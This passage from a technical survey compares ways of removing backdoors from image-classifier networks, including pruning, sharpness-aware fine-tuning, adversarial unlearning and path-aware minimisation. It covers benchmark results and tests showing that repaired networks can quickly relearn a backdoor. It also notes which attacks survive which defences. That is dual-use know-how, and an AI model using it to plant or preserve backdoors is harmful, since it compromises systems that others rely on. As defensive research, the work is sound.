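3. Compute the gradient again at the disturbed weights and use it to update the original ones.

Suppose two weights are 2 and 0.5, both have a gradient of 1, and ρ is 0.1. The method perturbs the first by 0.194 and the second by 0.012, so a weight four times as large moves about sixteen times as far.

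Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization (FT-SAM) replaces the assumption that a backdoor sits in a few separable neurons with the assumption that backdoor neurons have large weights. In networks with ten different backdoors, Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the norm of a neuron's weights and how much the trigger changed its activation. Under FT-SAM, neurons that responded more to the trigger also received larger gradients, which did not happen in plain fine-tuning. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate from 95.7% to 2.5%. Even with 500 images, the rate stayed below 5% for every attack.

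The correlation doesn't hold for every backdoor. DFST and LIRA can use filters with small norms, as the work on magnitude-based pruning showed, and FT-SAM would disturb those filters least. The setting ρ also matters. Zhu and colleagues raised it from 2 for CIFAR-10 to 8 for Tiny ImageNet, where Blended succeeded only 1.0% of the time after the repair. In *CL-Guard*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran FT-SAM with a benchmark's default settings on the same dataset and architecture, and Blended still succeeded 85.0% of the time. The experiments differ in other ways, so ρ may not explain the gap.

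### Inventing triggers and training them away

In adversarial unlearning, the defender uses a substitute for the trigger, which she doesn't have. She searches for a change to her clean images that makes the network misclassify them, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly. This training can change all the weights, whereas adversarial weight masking uses the changed images to train only a mask on the weights.

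Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, look for a single pattern δ that works on every image:

min over θ of max over δ of the average of *L*(*x* + δ; θ)

The length of δ must not exceed a fixed limit.

The obvious approach is to alternate between finding the best pattern and updating the weights, but Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times and got widely varying results. One reason is that each update treats the pattern as fixed, although the best pattern changes with the weights. That would do no harm if the search always found the exact maximum, but in practice it stops short. Their method, I-BAU, adds a correction to the gradient:

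∂*L*/∂θ + (dδ/dθ) · ∂*L*/∂δ

The second term estimates how the pattern would respond to a change in the weights. An example with one weight, θ, and a one-number pattern, δ, shows why this helps. Let the loss *L* be θδ − δ²/2, with θ = 1. The worst pattern is δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.5, the first term gives only 0.5. Since dδ/dθ is 1 and ∂*L*/∂δ is 0.5, the second term adds the missing 0.5. In a real network, I-BAU can only approximate the second term.

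I-BAU makes no assumption about the number of backdoor neurons or target classes. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers with seven targets in one CIFAR-10 network, I-BAU lowered average attack success from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.0% to 77.4%. The method assumes that one pattern of limited size, added to any image, can approximate the trigger. This may not hold for attacks that use a different trigger for each image. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of these, the input-aware attack, still succeeded 63.4% of the time after I-BAU, though Zhu and colleagues measured only 8.9% on the same dataset and architecture.

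I-BAU can also fail when its assumption appears to hold. BadNets uses the same patch in every image, but in both studies the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on Tiny ImageNet after I-BAU. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger images make the search for δ harder.

Wei and colleagues' own method, SAU, finds a separate perturbation for each image. Ordinary adversarial perturbations also make networks fail, and unlearning all of them lowers accuracy and may not affect the backdoor. SAU therefore concentrates on perturbations that make the original network and the network under repair give the same wrong answer. A trigger does this if it fooled the original network and still produces its target class after the repair.

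For each image, SAU looks for a perturbation Δ that maximises

0.01 · ½ · [*L*(*x* + Δ; θ) + *L*(*x* + Δ; θ₀)] − JS(*p*, *p*₀)

where θ₀ is the original weights, *p* and *p*₀ are the two networks' class probabilities for the perturbed image, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are equal. If the original network gives the perturbed image a wrong class *y*′, SAU then updates θ to reduce

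*L*(*x*; θ) − log(1 − *P*(*y*′ | *x* + Δ))

The second term moves the repaired network away from the wrong answer *y*′, but not specifically towards the right one. This may explain why recovery accuracy is sometimes lower than clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.06%, but the repaired network classified only 25.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.3% of clean ones.

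Wei and colleagues prove that a backdoor's success rate cannot exceed the worst-case error rate on a set of perturbations, provided the set includes the change the trigger makes. In their experiments, each pixel value could change by at most 0.2. WaNet's largest change averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU removed the backdoor, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where SAU failed. But SAU does not always fail when a trigger exceeds the limit. A white BadNets square changes a dark pixel by far more than 0.2, and SAU reduced that attack's success rate to 1.5% or less on both datasets.

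### Copying a fine-tuned teacher's attention

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) introduced NAD, which uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean data to serve as a teacher, then trains the other, called the student, to classify clean images while matching the teacher's attention maps. To compute a layer's attention map, she raises the size of each channel's output to a fixed power and adds up the results across channels:

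*A* = Σ |channel *i*|^*p*

The map shows where in the picture the layer responds most. The student is trained to minimise its classification loss plus λ times the distance between the two networks' maps, each scaled to length 1.

NAD relies on fine-tuning having already turned the teacher's attention away from the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues question what the student can gain if it has not. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with 2,500 clean images, the Blended, LF and SSBA attacks still worked 55% to 75% of the time after NAD, compared with 82% to 94% after plain fine-tuning. NAD did better, but both methods failed against all three attacks. The student also trains only on clean images, so it never learns directly where the teacher's attention falls when a trigger is present.

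NAD can damage the main task too. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on German traffic signs, it reduced a BadNets network's accuracy from 97.7% to 15.2%. They attribute such losses partly to NAD randomly mirroring training pictures, which is harmless for a picture of a truck but changes the meaning of some signs. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also report that NAD leaves some backdoors active and lowers accuracy. To address this, they train the student to also match how different attention features in the teacher relate to one another.

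### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

A defender can also reconstruct the trigger, add it to her clean images, and fine-tune the network to label them correctly. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger separately for every class, which is slow when there are many classes. Xu and colleagues describe a newer method, BTI-DBF, that avoids this by working with the network's internal features. It trains a generator, a second network that alters images, so that the altered images differ from the originals as much as possible in their backdoor features and as little as possible in their benign ones. A variant then fine-tunes the network on the generator's triggers.

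BTI-DBF therefore still has to separate benign features from the rest, though it doesn't have to separate neurons to delete from neurons to keep. In network 2 of the toy example, the trigger works by raising *h*2, which the network also needs for clean images of class B. If the method treated *h*2 as a benign feature, the generator would learn not to change it and could not reproduce the trigger. Xu and colleagues also note that the recovered trigger is not guaranteed to be the true one, so fine-tuning may leave the real backdoor in place.

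### Choosing neurons first, then training

Like Fine-Pruning, later hybrids select neurons before training, but they use newer methods for one or both steps. Zhu and colleagues tried several combinations on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after each combination was applied. "Pruning" means removing the neurons least active on clean data, and CLA is an attack that leaves labels unchanged.

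| Repair | Blended | CLA | LF | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 82.2 | 10.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 |
| Pruning | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 8.3 | 78.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Pruning, then FT-SAM | 5.4 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| ANP | 57.4 | 0.2 | 26.4 | 16.2 |
| ANP, then fine-tuning | 42.3 | 6.4 | 63.3 | 35.5 |
| ANP, then FT-SAM | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| FT-SAM | 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

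Pruning alone left all four backdoors intact, so it evidently removed the wrong neurons. But fine-tuning worked far better after pruning than before it on three of the four attacks. Pruning had cut clean accuracy by roughly ten points, which left larger errors for fine-tuning to correct. This supports the suggestion that pruning can help by disturbing a network that fits its data too well, even if it misses the backdoor neurons.

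FT-SAM worked better alone than after pruning against all four attacks, and about as well alone as after ANP. Plain fine-tuning after ANP made the LF and SSBA backdoors stronger, so ANP may have only suppressed them without removing them.

CL-Guard, the method of Xiao and colleagues, selects the neurons to protect instead of the ones to delete.

1. For each clean image, trace the network's answer backwards through the layers to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it.
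2. Grade the top quarter of each layer as important and the next quarter as secondary, then combine the grades across images and classes.
3. Keep all the important neurons, about 30% of the total, and add randomly chosen secondary ones to reach 60%. Try several random choices and keep the most accurate.
4. Train on clean data with the other 40% switched off.
5. Train a sparse and a full version of the network together. They share the layers that extract features but have separate final layers, and each learns partly from the other's answers. The sparse version is the finished network.

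The method assumes that backdoor neurons contribute little to classifying clean images. They need not be few or completely dormant, but if the main task relies on them, they could end up in the protected set. Xiao and colleagues say that later training weakens any backdoor neurons left there. They tested eleven attacks, but not Narcissus, Adap-Blend or Grond, which would have been harder tests of this claim.

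They summarise their results with a security effectiveness index (SEI):

SEI = (drop in attack success − loss of clean accuracy) / original attack success × 100%

The index is the drop in attack success minus the loss in accuracy, divided by the original attack success. A gain in accuracy counts as zero loss, and a negative index counts as zero. Against the Blended attack on Tiny ImageNet, CL-Guard lowered attack success from 97.43% to 0.69% and accuracy from 56.43% to 51.20%, so its index is (96.74 − 5.23) / 97.43, or 93.9%. CL-Guard's index averaged 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

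The index doesn't include recovery accuracy, and a network that loses nearly all its accuracy can still score well if its accuracy was low to begin with. Suppose a defender replaced the BadNets network for Tiny ImageNet with one that gives every picture the same wrong label, different from the target class. Attack success would drop from 99.96% to zero and accuracy from 56.7% to 0.5%, the share of pictures in that one class. The replacement would score 43.8%, higher than the 27.5% that ANP averaged on the same dataset.

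## Pruning and fine-tuning measured side by side

Researchers who develop a repair method choose the attacks, networks and settings they test it with, so results from different papers can rarely be compared directly. A few studies have tested both pruning and fine-tuning on the same networks.

### The largest benchmark

In 2024, Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 defences against eight attacks. They planted each attack at three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%) in four architectures and on three datasets (CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet), which made 288 combinations. They gave each defence 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten random selections of images, for a total of 122,236 runs.

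Nine of the defences are classed as pruning and seven as fine-tuning. The pruning group includes methods that delete nothing, such as capping and the neural polarizer. Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, both from 2018, served as the baselines.

No other pruning method had better medians than Fine-Pruning for clean accuracy, attack success and recovery together. ANP, BNP, CLP and the neural polarizer came close. AWM and RNP preserved accuracy but usually left the backdoor working, and both did worse overall than ANP, which they were meant to improve on.

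Among the newer fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly improved on plain fine-tuning. Both lost slightly more accuracy, but had lower median attack success, better recovery and less variation between tests. I-BAU did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three of these measures.

Fine-Pruning, BNP and CLP had low median attack success, but the backdoor still worked in a substantial share of tests. A defender with one network to repair can't tell from a low median whether the backdoor in that network will survive. Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks to remove for most pruning methods and most fine-tuning methods.

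### From 2 to 100 clean images per class

The same team introduced IMS, the method with an invertible mask, in 2025. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* compares it with six other pruning methods and three fine-tuning methods on the same range of attacks, datasets and architectures. Besides attack success, it reports the accuracy loss, as a share of the accuracy before the repair, and a similar ratio for recovery:

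recovery gap = 1 − recovery accuracy after repair / clean accuracy before

If a network classified 90% of clean images correctly before the repair, a recovery gap of 30% means it classifies 63% of triggered images correctly after it.

The table shows median accuracy loss, attack success rate and recovery gap, in that order. All are percentages, and lower is better. NFT and FMP are two further methods that learn pruning masks.

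| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2 / 29.5 / 66.5 | 6.2 / 6.0 / 56.1 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 36.7 |
| ANP | 0.0 / 51.4 / 65.8 | 0.0 / 25.2 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 16.7 / 56.9 |
| AWM | 0.0 / 79.0 / 87.2 | 0.0 / 74.7 / 86.6 | 0.4 / 66.5 / 82.1 |
| RNP | 0.0 / 71.1 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 80.6 / 89.6 |
| NFT | 8.6 / 48.6 / 75.0 | 3.8 / 52.0 / 70.3 | 1.4 / 34.5 / 59.0 |
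| FMP | 5.4 / 76.7 / 90.5 | 3.3 / 59.0 / 80.6 | 0.4 / 32.0 / 55.7 |
| IMS | 17.3 / 5.6 / 38.9 | 9.8 / 4.7 / 28.5 | 6.5 / 4.2 / 21.2 |
| BTI-DBF (fine-tuning) | 26.0 / 4.6 / 56.4 | 14.7 / 2.4 / 45.2 | 7.8 / 1.9 / 24.4 |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 19.0 / 4.6 / 55.3 | 3.6 / 4.8 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 3.3 / 15.5 |
| SAU (fine-tuning) | 23.5 / 1.9 / 57.7 | 11.6 / 2.0 / 42.1 | 4.5 / 2.3 / 37.1 |

With two images per class, a defender has to choose between accuracy and security. ANP had no median accuracy loss, but attacks still succeeded 51.4% of the time. IMS and FT-SAM cut attack success to 5.6% and 4.6%, but the networks lost 17.3% and 19.0% of their accuracy. Every method that kept the accuracy loss below 10% left attack success at 29.5% or more.

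An accuracy loss of zero can mean that the defence changed the network very little. RNP had no median accuracy loss at any amount of data, but attacks still succeeded at least 71% of the time.

With 100 images per class, FT-SAM lowered attack success to 3.3% with no median accuracy loss. IMS removed backdoors almost as well but still reduced accuracy by 6.5%.

Dunnett and colleagues found in their benchmark that pruning held up better than fine-tuning when clean data were scarce. They attribute this to overfitting, since a method that can adjust every weight may fit a handful of images too closely. The accuracy results in their table support this finding. Going from 100 images per class to 2 raised the accuracy loss by 19 points for both FT-SAM and SAU, by 10.8 for IMS and not at all for ANP. But the attack success rate after ANP rose from 16.7% to 51.4%, so ANP removed backdoors less effectively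 with less data even though its accuracy loss didn't increase.

The IMS paper says its method loses less accuracy than the fine-tuning methods with both 2 and 10 images per class. With 10, IMS lost less than BTI-DBF and SAU but more than FT-SAM (9.8% versus 3.6%). The comparison comes from the paper that proposed IMS, so an independent test would be stronger evidence for the method.

### How many triggered images get their correct label back

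If a repaired network classified triggered images as accurately as clean ones, its recovery gap would equal its accuracy loss. Subtracting the median accuracy loss from the median recovery gap therefore gives a rough estimate of how much the trigger still disturbs recognition. The estimate is rough because the difference between two medians may not equal the median of the differences.

| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
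|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | 21.6 | 18.7 | 14.7 |
| BTI-DBF | 30.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 |
| FT-SAM | 36.3 | 30.1 | 15.5 |
| SAU | 34.2 | 30.5 | 32.6 |

IMS has the smallest difference in every column, which is the best result for pruning in the comparison. FT-SAM nearly matches it with 100 images per class. With little data, IMS and FT-SAM suppress backdoors about equally well, but IMS restores the correct label more often.

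Attack success and recovery can diverge widely, as SAU's results show. For a network with an original accuracy of 90%, SAU's medians with 100 images per class imply that the repaired network classifies 86% of clean images correctly but only 57% of triggered ones. Attacks succeed on only 2.3% of triggered images, so about 41% receive some other wrong label. This is consistent with SAU's training objective, which does not specifically reward the correct label.

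Some of the recovery gap may be unavoidable. A Blended trigger covers the whole picture with another image, so even a network that never had a backdoor might misclassify some of the resulting images. The recovery gap doesn't correct for this. Dunnett and colleagues found that, among the methods they surveyed, only SAU's developers had measured recovery.

### Family averages over twelve attacks

Xu and colleagues tested four pruning and five fine-tuning methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table below shows their published results averaged over the 12 existing attacks. The averages leave out Grond, which the researchers designed to resist such defences. The last column shows how many attacks each defence reduced to a success rate below 20%.

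| Defence | Mean attack success, % | Mean accuracy lost, in points | Attacks below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 56.3 | 0.9 | 5 of 12 |
| CLP | 22.7 | 2.0 | 9 of 12 |
| RNP | 22.7 | 3.8 | 8 of 12 |
| ANP | 15.8 | 1.9 | 8 of 12 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.7 | 2.0 | 6 of 12 |
| BTI-DBF with unlearning | 38.0 | 3.4 | 7 of 12 |
| FST | 30.7 | 2.1 | 7 of 12 |
| I-BAU | 28.4 | 4.2 | 8 of 12 |
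| FT-SAM | 5.4 | 1.8 | 10 of 12 |

Pruning and fine-tuning methods have almost the same average, at 29.4% and 29.0%. Results vary much more within each family than between the two, so the choice of method matters more than the choice of family. The averages also depend on which methods a study includes. Without Fine-Pruning, the pruning average drops to 20.4%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is generally more effective than pruning. Their results support this for FT-SAM and for some attacks. Against Narcissus, the average attack success rate was 84.5% after pruning and 64.2% after fine-tuning. Against Adap-Blend, it was 66.1% after pruning and 33.3% after fine-tuning. But pruning did better against Blended, where the rate was 39.7% after pruning and 62.0% after fine-tuning.

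The clearest reversal is DFBA, the weight-editing attack, whose average success rate was 5.0% after pruning and 54.6% after fine-tuning. All four pruning methods brought it below 10%, as expected for a backdoor confined to a few neurons. The fine-tuning average is high because the attack still succeeded every time after I-BAU and BTI-DBF, and 57.6% of the time after FST. Plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM reduced it to 10.1% and 5.2%, so fine-tuning can remove this backdoor too.

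FT-SAM kept only part of its lead on harder data. On ImageNet200, with an InceptionNeXt network, its average attack success rate over eight existing attacks was 32.9%, about the same as I-BAU's 32.8%, though I-BAU reduced accuracy far more. CLP, the only pruning method in that test, averaged 69.4%. FT-SAM failed against AdvDoor (98.9%), Narcissus (83.4%) and SSDT (76.0%), an attack that works only on images from certain classes. It reduced the other five to 2.2% or less.

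The methods in these comparisons differ both in how they locate the backdoor and in how they change the network, so the results don't isolate the effect of either. Iwahana and colleagues kept the way of locating the backdoor constant by using the same estimate of the trigger's effect for pruning and fine-tuning. Pruning left attack success at 69.9% for the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% for Blended on traffic signs, while fine-tuning lowered it consistently across all their attacks. In this case at least, the way of changing the network affected how well the defense worked.

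### Why rankings differ between papers

Published results differ especially widely for RNP. Its developers reported an average attack success rate of 5.0% after repair. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 22.7%, and the IMS paper reported a median of 80.6% with 100 images per class.

The first two studies used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images. The third added other architectures and harder datasets, and a third of its backdoors were planted by poisoning only 1% of the training data. The RNP paper had reported trouble at such low poisoning rates and on small architectures such as EfficientNet. Each study's result may be correct for the conditions it tested.

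Default settings have a similar effect. Dunnett and colleagues used ANP with a perturbation budget of 0.4 on every architecture, although Wu and Wang had found that training MobileNet-V2 with that budget did not converge. In the benchmark, ANP left noticeably more of the backdoor in MobileNetV3. The benchmark also used a CLP threshold of 3 throughout, while CLP's developers had needed about 9 for VGG-16. Fixed settings put these methods at a disadvantage, but a defender cannot tune them properly either.

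Researchers classify Fine-Pruning as a pruning method, but its second half is ordinary fine-tuning, which complicates any comparison between pruning and fine-tuning. When ANP or CLP fails to beat Fine-Pruning, the reason may be that it lacks a training step to repair the network after pruning, rather than that it chooses worse neurons.

Its rank also varies. It was the best pruning method in the 2024 benchmark but the worst of the four that Xu and colleagues tested, although they gave it 2,500 clean images, five times as many as they gave ANP. More data evidently doesn't always help. In the IMS comparison, the method's median attack success rate rose from 6.0% to 12.4% when the clean set grew from 10 to 100 images per class. Fine-tuning on the larger set may have restored accuracy while disturbing the backdoor less, but the study did not test this.

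Some results also rely on information that no defender has. According to *TARE*, the BackdoorBench toolkit sets ANP's pruning threshold using attack success on the test set. With a rule that doesn't use attack success, the accuracy loss that ANP causes in a network without a backdoor rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points in one test and from 1.8 to 6.8 in another.

*TARE* also attributes part of fine-tuning's apparent advantage to how BackdoorBench trains the backdoored networks. Training usually ends with a reduced learning rate, which improves accuracy. For WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack, BackdoorBench schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, but training stops at epoch 100. These networks therefore remain slightly undertrained, and fine-tuning completes their training.

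The researchers trained a "twin" for each backdoored network, using the same recipe but almost no poisoned images. With WaNet's original schedule, three repairs that include fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points. With a corrected schedule, they lowered it by 0.8 points. FT-SAM's effect also changed, from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 1.1.

The three attacks are among the eight in both the 2024 benchmark and the IMS comparison, which used BackdoorBench's default attacks. FT-SAM's median accuracy loss of zero may therefore make it look somewhat better than it is. The ranking of methods is probably less affected, since correcting the schedule for WaNet reversed the order of only 3 of 28 pairs of defences, none by a reliable margin.

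### Accuracy losses that an average conceals

A defender often doesn't know whether her network has a backdoor, so she also needs to know what a repair costs if it has none. On twins of BadNets networks, *TARE* measured these losses on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Accuracy lost without a backdoor, in points |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.13 |
| NAD | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | 1.05 |
| ANP | 2.49 |
| SAU | 2.70 |
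| I-BAU | 5.70 |

Suppose a network has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. SAU lowers accuracy by 2.70 points on networks without a backdoor and by 1.39 points on backdoored ones, so the expected drop is 0.9 · 2.70 + 0.1 · 1.39 = 2.6 points. Plain fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 1.01 points on backdoored networks, and its expected drop is 0.2 points. The drop also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In a separate test, Fine-Pruning lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

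Overall accuracy can also hide serious damage to individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) repaired a CIFAR-100 network with D3, a method that trains the weights away from their backdoored values. Attack success dropped to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions.

A large loss of accuracy in one class can be hard to see in overall accuracy. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, and gains in other classes can cancel even that. A road-sign network with 43 classes could become much worse at recognising stop signs while its overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Song and colleagues found large class losses across a range of repair methods, including in classes the attack did not target. A defender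 can check for these losses with 100 clean images per class, but not with two.

### Computing cost and interpretability

Pruning sometimes takes very little compute. CLP runs in seconds, and Fine-Pruning needs no training until its second half, when it fine-tunes the network. Methods that learn a pruning mask take more compute. Among the fine-tuning methods, each step of FT-SAM takes about twice as long as a step of ordinary fine-tuning because it computes a second gradient.

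The slowest methods in both families search for substitute triggers, so pruning isn't necessarily faster than fine-tuning. This search takes up most of IMS's running time, and doubling the image size roughly triples the total time. Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every class, so Dunnett and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10.

Interpretability is a more consistent advantage of pruning. Pruning leaves the defender with a list of deleted channels that she can inspect or restore one at a time. The list is short in IMS, where the share of channels that were candidates for removal varied by network and dataset but was at most 13%. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. Xu and colleagues suspect that it often works better for this reason, since it can also correct neurons that a pruning method would overlook.

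Pruning and fine-tuning differ only in how much a defender can learn from them. When Xu and colleagues compared a BadNets network before and after FT-SAM, they found that a few neurons had changed much more than the rest, so fine-tuning also gives a defender some information. A list of pruned channels doesn't show that those channels carried the backdoor, though IMS partly checks this with its inverse mask.

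### Choosing a method

The results suggest different choices for different defenders, mainly according to how much clean data they have.

- With no clean data, the defender needs a data-free method. CLP is the quickest, but it depends heavily on the architecture and did poorly on PreAct-ResNet18, where OTBR was much more reliable.
- With about two images per class, IMS has the best balance of attack success and recovery. She should expect to lose about a sixth of the network's accuracy.
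- With about ten, FT-SAM preserves more accuracy and IMS gives more triggered images their correct label. IMS is the better choice if a wrong answer of any kind is dangerous, as with road signs.
- With 100 or more, FT-SAM is the strongest general choice. SAU leaves slightly lower attack success but recovers far fewer triggered images, so it suits a system such as a face-recognition lock, where the main danger is that an intruder passes as one particular person.
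- If she suspects that someone edited the weights directly, the DFBA results favour pruning or FT-SAM over I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF.
- If a backdoor is unlikely, plain fine-tuning costs the least accuracy, but it leaves many backdoors in place.

These choices apply to convolutional image classifiers and to attacks like those in the tests. None of the nine methods that Xu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 reduced Grond's success rate below 76%.

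## Whether the backdoor is gone or only silenced

A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger rarely produces the target class any more, but the network may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. In network 1 of the toy example, *h*3 detects the trigger, and the output layer adds three times *h*3 to logit B. A defence that changed this factor from 3 to 0 would reduce attack success to zero, but *h*3 would still respond to every triggered image.

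The leftover detector matters if somebody trains the network again. For example, a user might fine-tune the repaired network on new pictures that include a triggered class-A image labelled B. If the network gives class B a probability of 0.12, the gradient for the missing factor is (0.12 − 1) · 1 = −0.88, so training strongly favours restoring it. A clean network has no such detector, so training would have to build one first.

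### Relearning from a few triggered images

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) used this difference as a test. They repaired backdoored networks and then retrained them for five epochs on a small set of images, a few of which had the trigger and the target label. For CIFAR-10 the set had 1,000 images, including five triggered ones for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, an attack that leaves labels unchanged. The attacker had poisoned about 2,500 images.

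As controls, they ran the same test on a clean network and on a backdoored network that they had repaired by fine-tuning it on correctly labeled images containing the true trigger. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 in percent.

| Network | Average before retraining | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
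| Repaired with true trigger | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 |

All five practical defences appeared to have removed the backdoors, but the networks relearned them. Across the study's datasets and architectures, attack success recovered on average by about 82% after ANP, which prunes neurons, and by 85% after FST (feature shift tuning), which retrains the network.

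The comparison with a clean network rules out the simplest explanation, that a few triggered images are enough to plant a new backdoor. Min and colleagues used five BadNets images because ten would have raised attack success considerably in a clean network too. The test therefore shows that a repaired network needs far fewer triggered images than a clean one to learn the backdoor.

The network repaired with the true trigger did not relearn its backdoor quickly, so a network that once had a backdoor does not always do so. This result is weaker evidence that the repair erased anything. The repair trained the network to label triggered images correctly, and that training may make it resist retraining even if it still contains a trigger detector.

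A defender does not have the trigger, so she cannot run this test. The result matters most to her if she plans to fine-tune the repaired network on data that might also contain poisoned pictures.

### How far a repair moves the weights

To explain the quick relearning, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored network it came from:

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · *W*₀ + *t* · *W*₁

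Here *W*₀ and *W*₁ are the backdoored and repaired weights, and *t* runs from 0 to 1. Each mixture was tested for its backdoor error, the share of triggered images that do not receive the target class.

This kind of analysis is called linear mode connectivity. Two networks are linearly connected if the error does not rise anywhere on the straight line between their weights. A rise is called a barrier, and it suggests that the networks lie in separate basins, which are regions of weights with low loss.

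Min and colleagues found large changes in backdoor error between the backdoored network and each repaired one, and concluded that they lie in different basins. Some change is unavoidable, because a successfully repaired network must have a high backdoor error and the original network a low one. Where the change happens on the line between the two networks is more informative. When the repair used the practical defences, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. When the repair used the true trigger, attack success was still 2% or less at that point and stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80%.

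Their explanation is that ordinary repairs move the weights far enough to disable the trigger but leave them so close to the backdoored weights that a little retraining can move them back. The mixtures alone cannot prove this, because some other property of the true-trigger repair might protect it. A method that deliberately increases the distance from the backdoored weights is a better test.

### Path-aware minimisation

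Path-aware minimisation (PAM), which Min and colleagues propose, is such a method. It minimises

*L*(*x*; *W* + ρ · *d* / ‖*d*‖), with *d* = *W*₀ − *W*

where *W* is the current weights and ρ is a step size. The images *x* are clean images and images with triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, all with correct labels. Each update has three parts.

1. From the current weights, take a step of length ρ back towards the backdoored weights.
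2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Use this gradient to update the current weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, which were (4, 3) in the backdoored network and are now (1, −1). The difference *d* is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient at (1.3, −0.6) and applies it to (1, −1). The backdoor is stronger at the intermediate point, so the gradient can still push against it after the current weights have stopped responding to the trigger. (At the start *d* is zero and has no direction, so an implementation has to begin with an ordinary update.)

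On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAM reduced average attack success to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success after retraining was 7.5%, and accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. A larger ρ moved the weights further from the backdoored ones and made relearning harder, which supports the explanation based on distance.

Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and LC, but a defender does not know which attack she faces. They suggest choosing ρ by clean accuracy and report that results change little when ρ is above 0.3.

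PAM also depends on the quality of the reconstructed triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PAM against ten attacks and found that retraining raised average attack success from 12.9% to 45.2%. For Narcissus, whose trigger resembles the target class, the rate rose from zero to 72.7%.

Their own method, BI-BAU, does not use reconstructed triggers. It searches for a perturbation of each clean image that fools the backdoored network but preserves the image's main content, then trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. It also measures how far the weights have moved in a way that depends on the images:

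distance = average of (*g* · (θ − θ₀))²

Here θ₀ is the backdoored weights, θ is the current weights, and *g* is the gradient of the log-probability for one image. A change in the weights adds to the distance only if it affects the network's outputs on the images used to measure it. BI-BAU penalises distance on clean images and rewards it on perturbed ones, so the network should move away from the backdoor without losing performance on the main task.

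After retraining, attack success averaged 12.5% for BI-BAU and 10.0% for repair with the true trigger. In a smaller test with four attacks, attack success was still 65.7% after adversarial training alone and then retraining. Adding two terms aimed at the backdoor, one of which rewards distance, cut this to 6.8%.

BI-BAU lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2% on average over the ten attacks. When the researchers deliberately entangled the backdoor's features with those of the target class, BI-BAU still prevented relearning, but accuracy dropped by about 18 points. Even a repair that uses the true trigger may not last. Such a repair reduced the success rate of Refool, an attack that imitates a reflection, to 2.6%, but the rate later returned to 70.8%.

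### Measuring what remains inside the network

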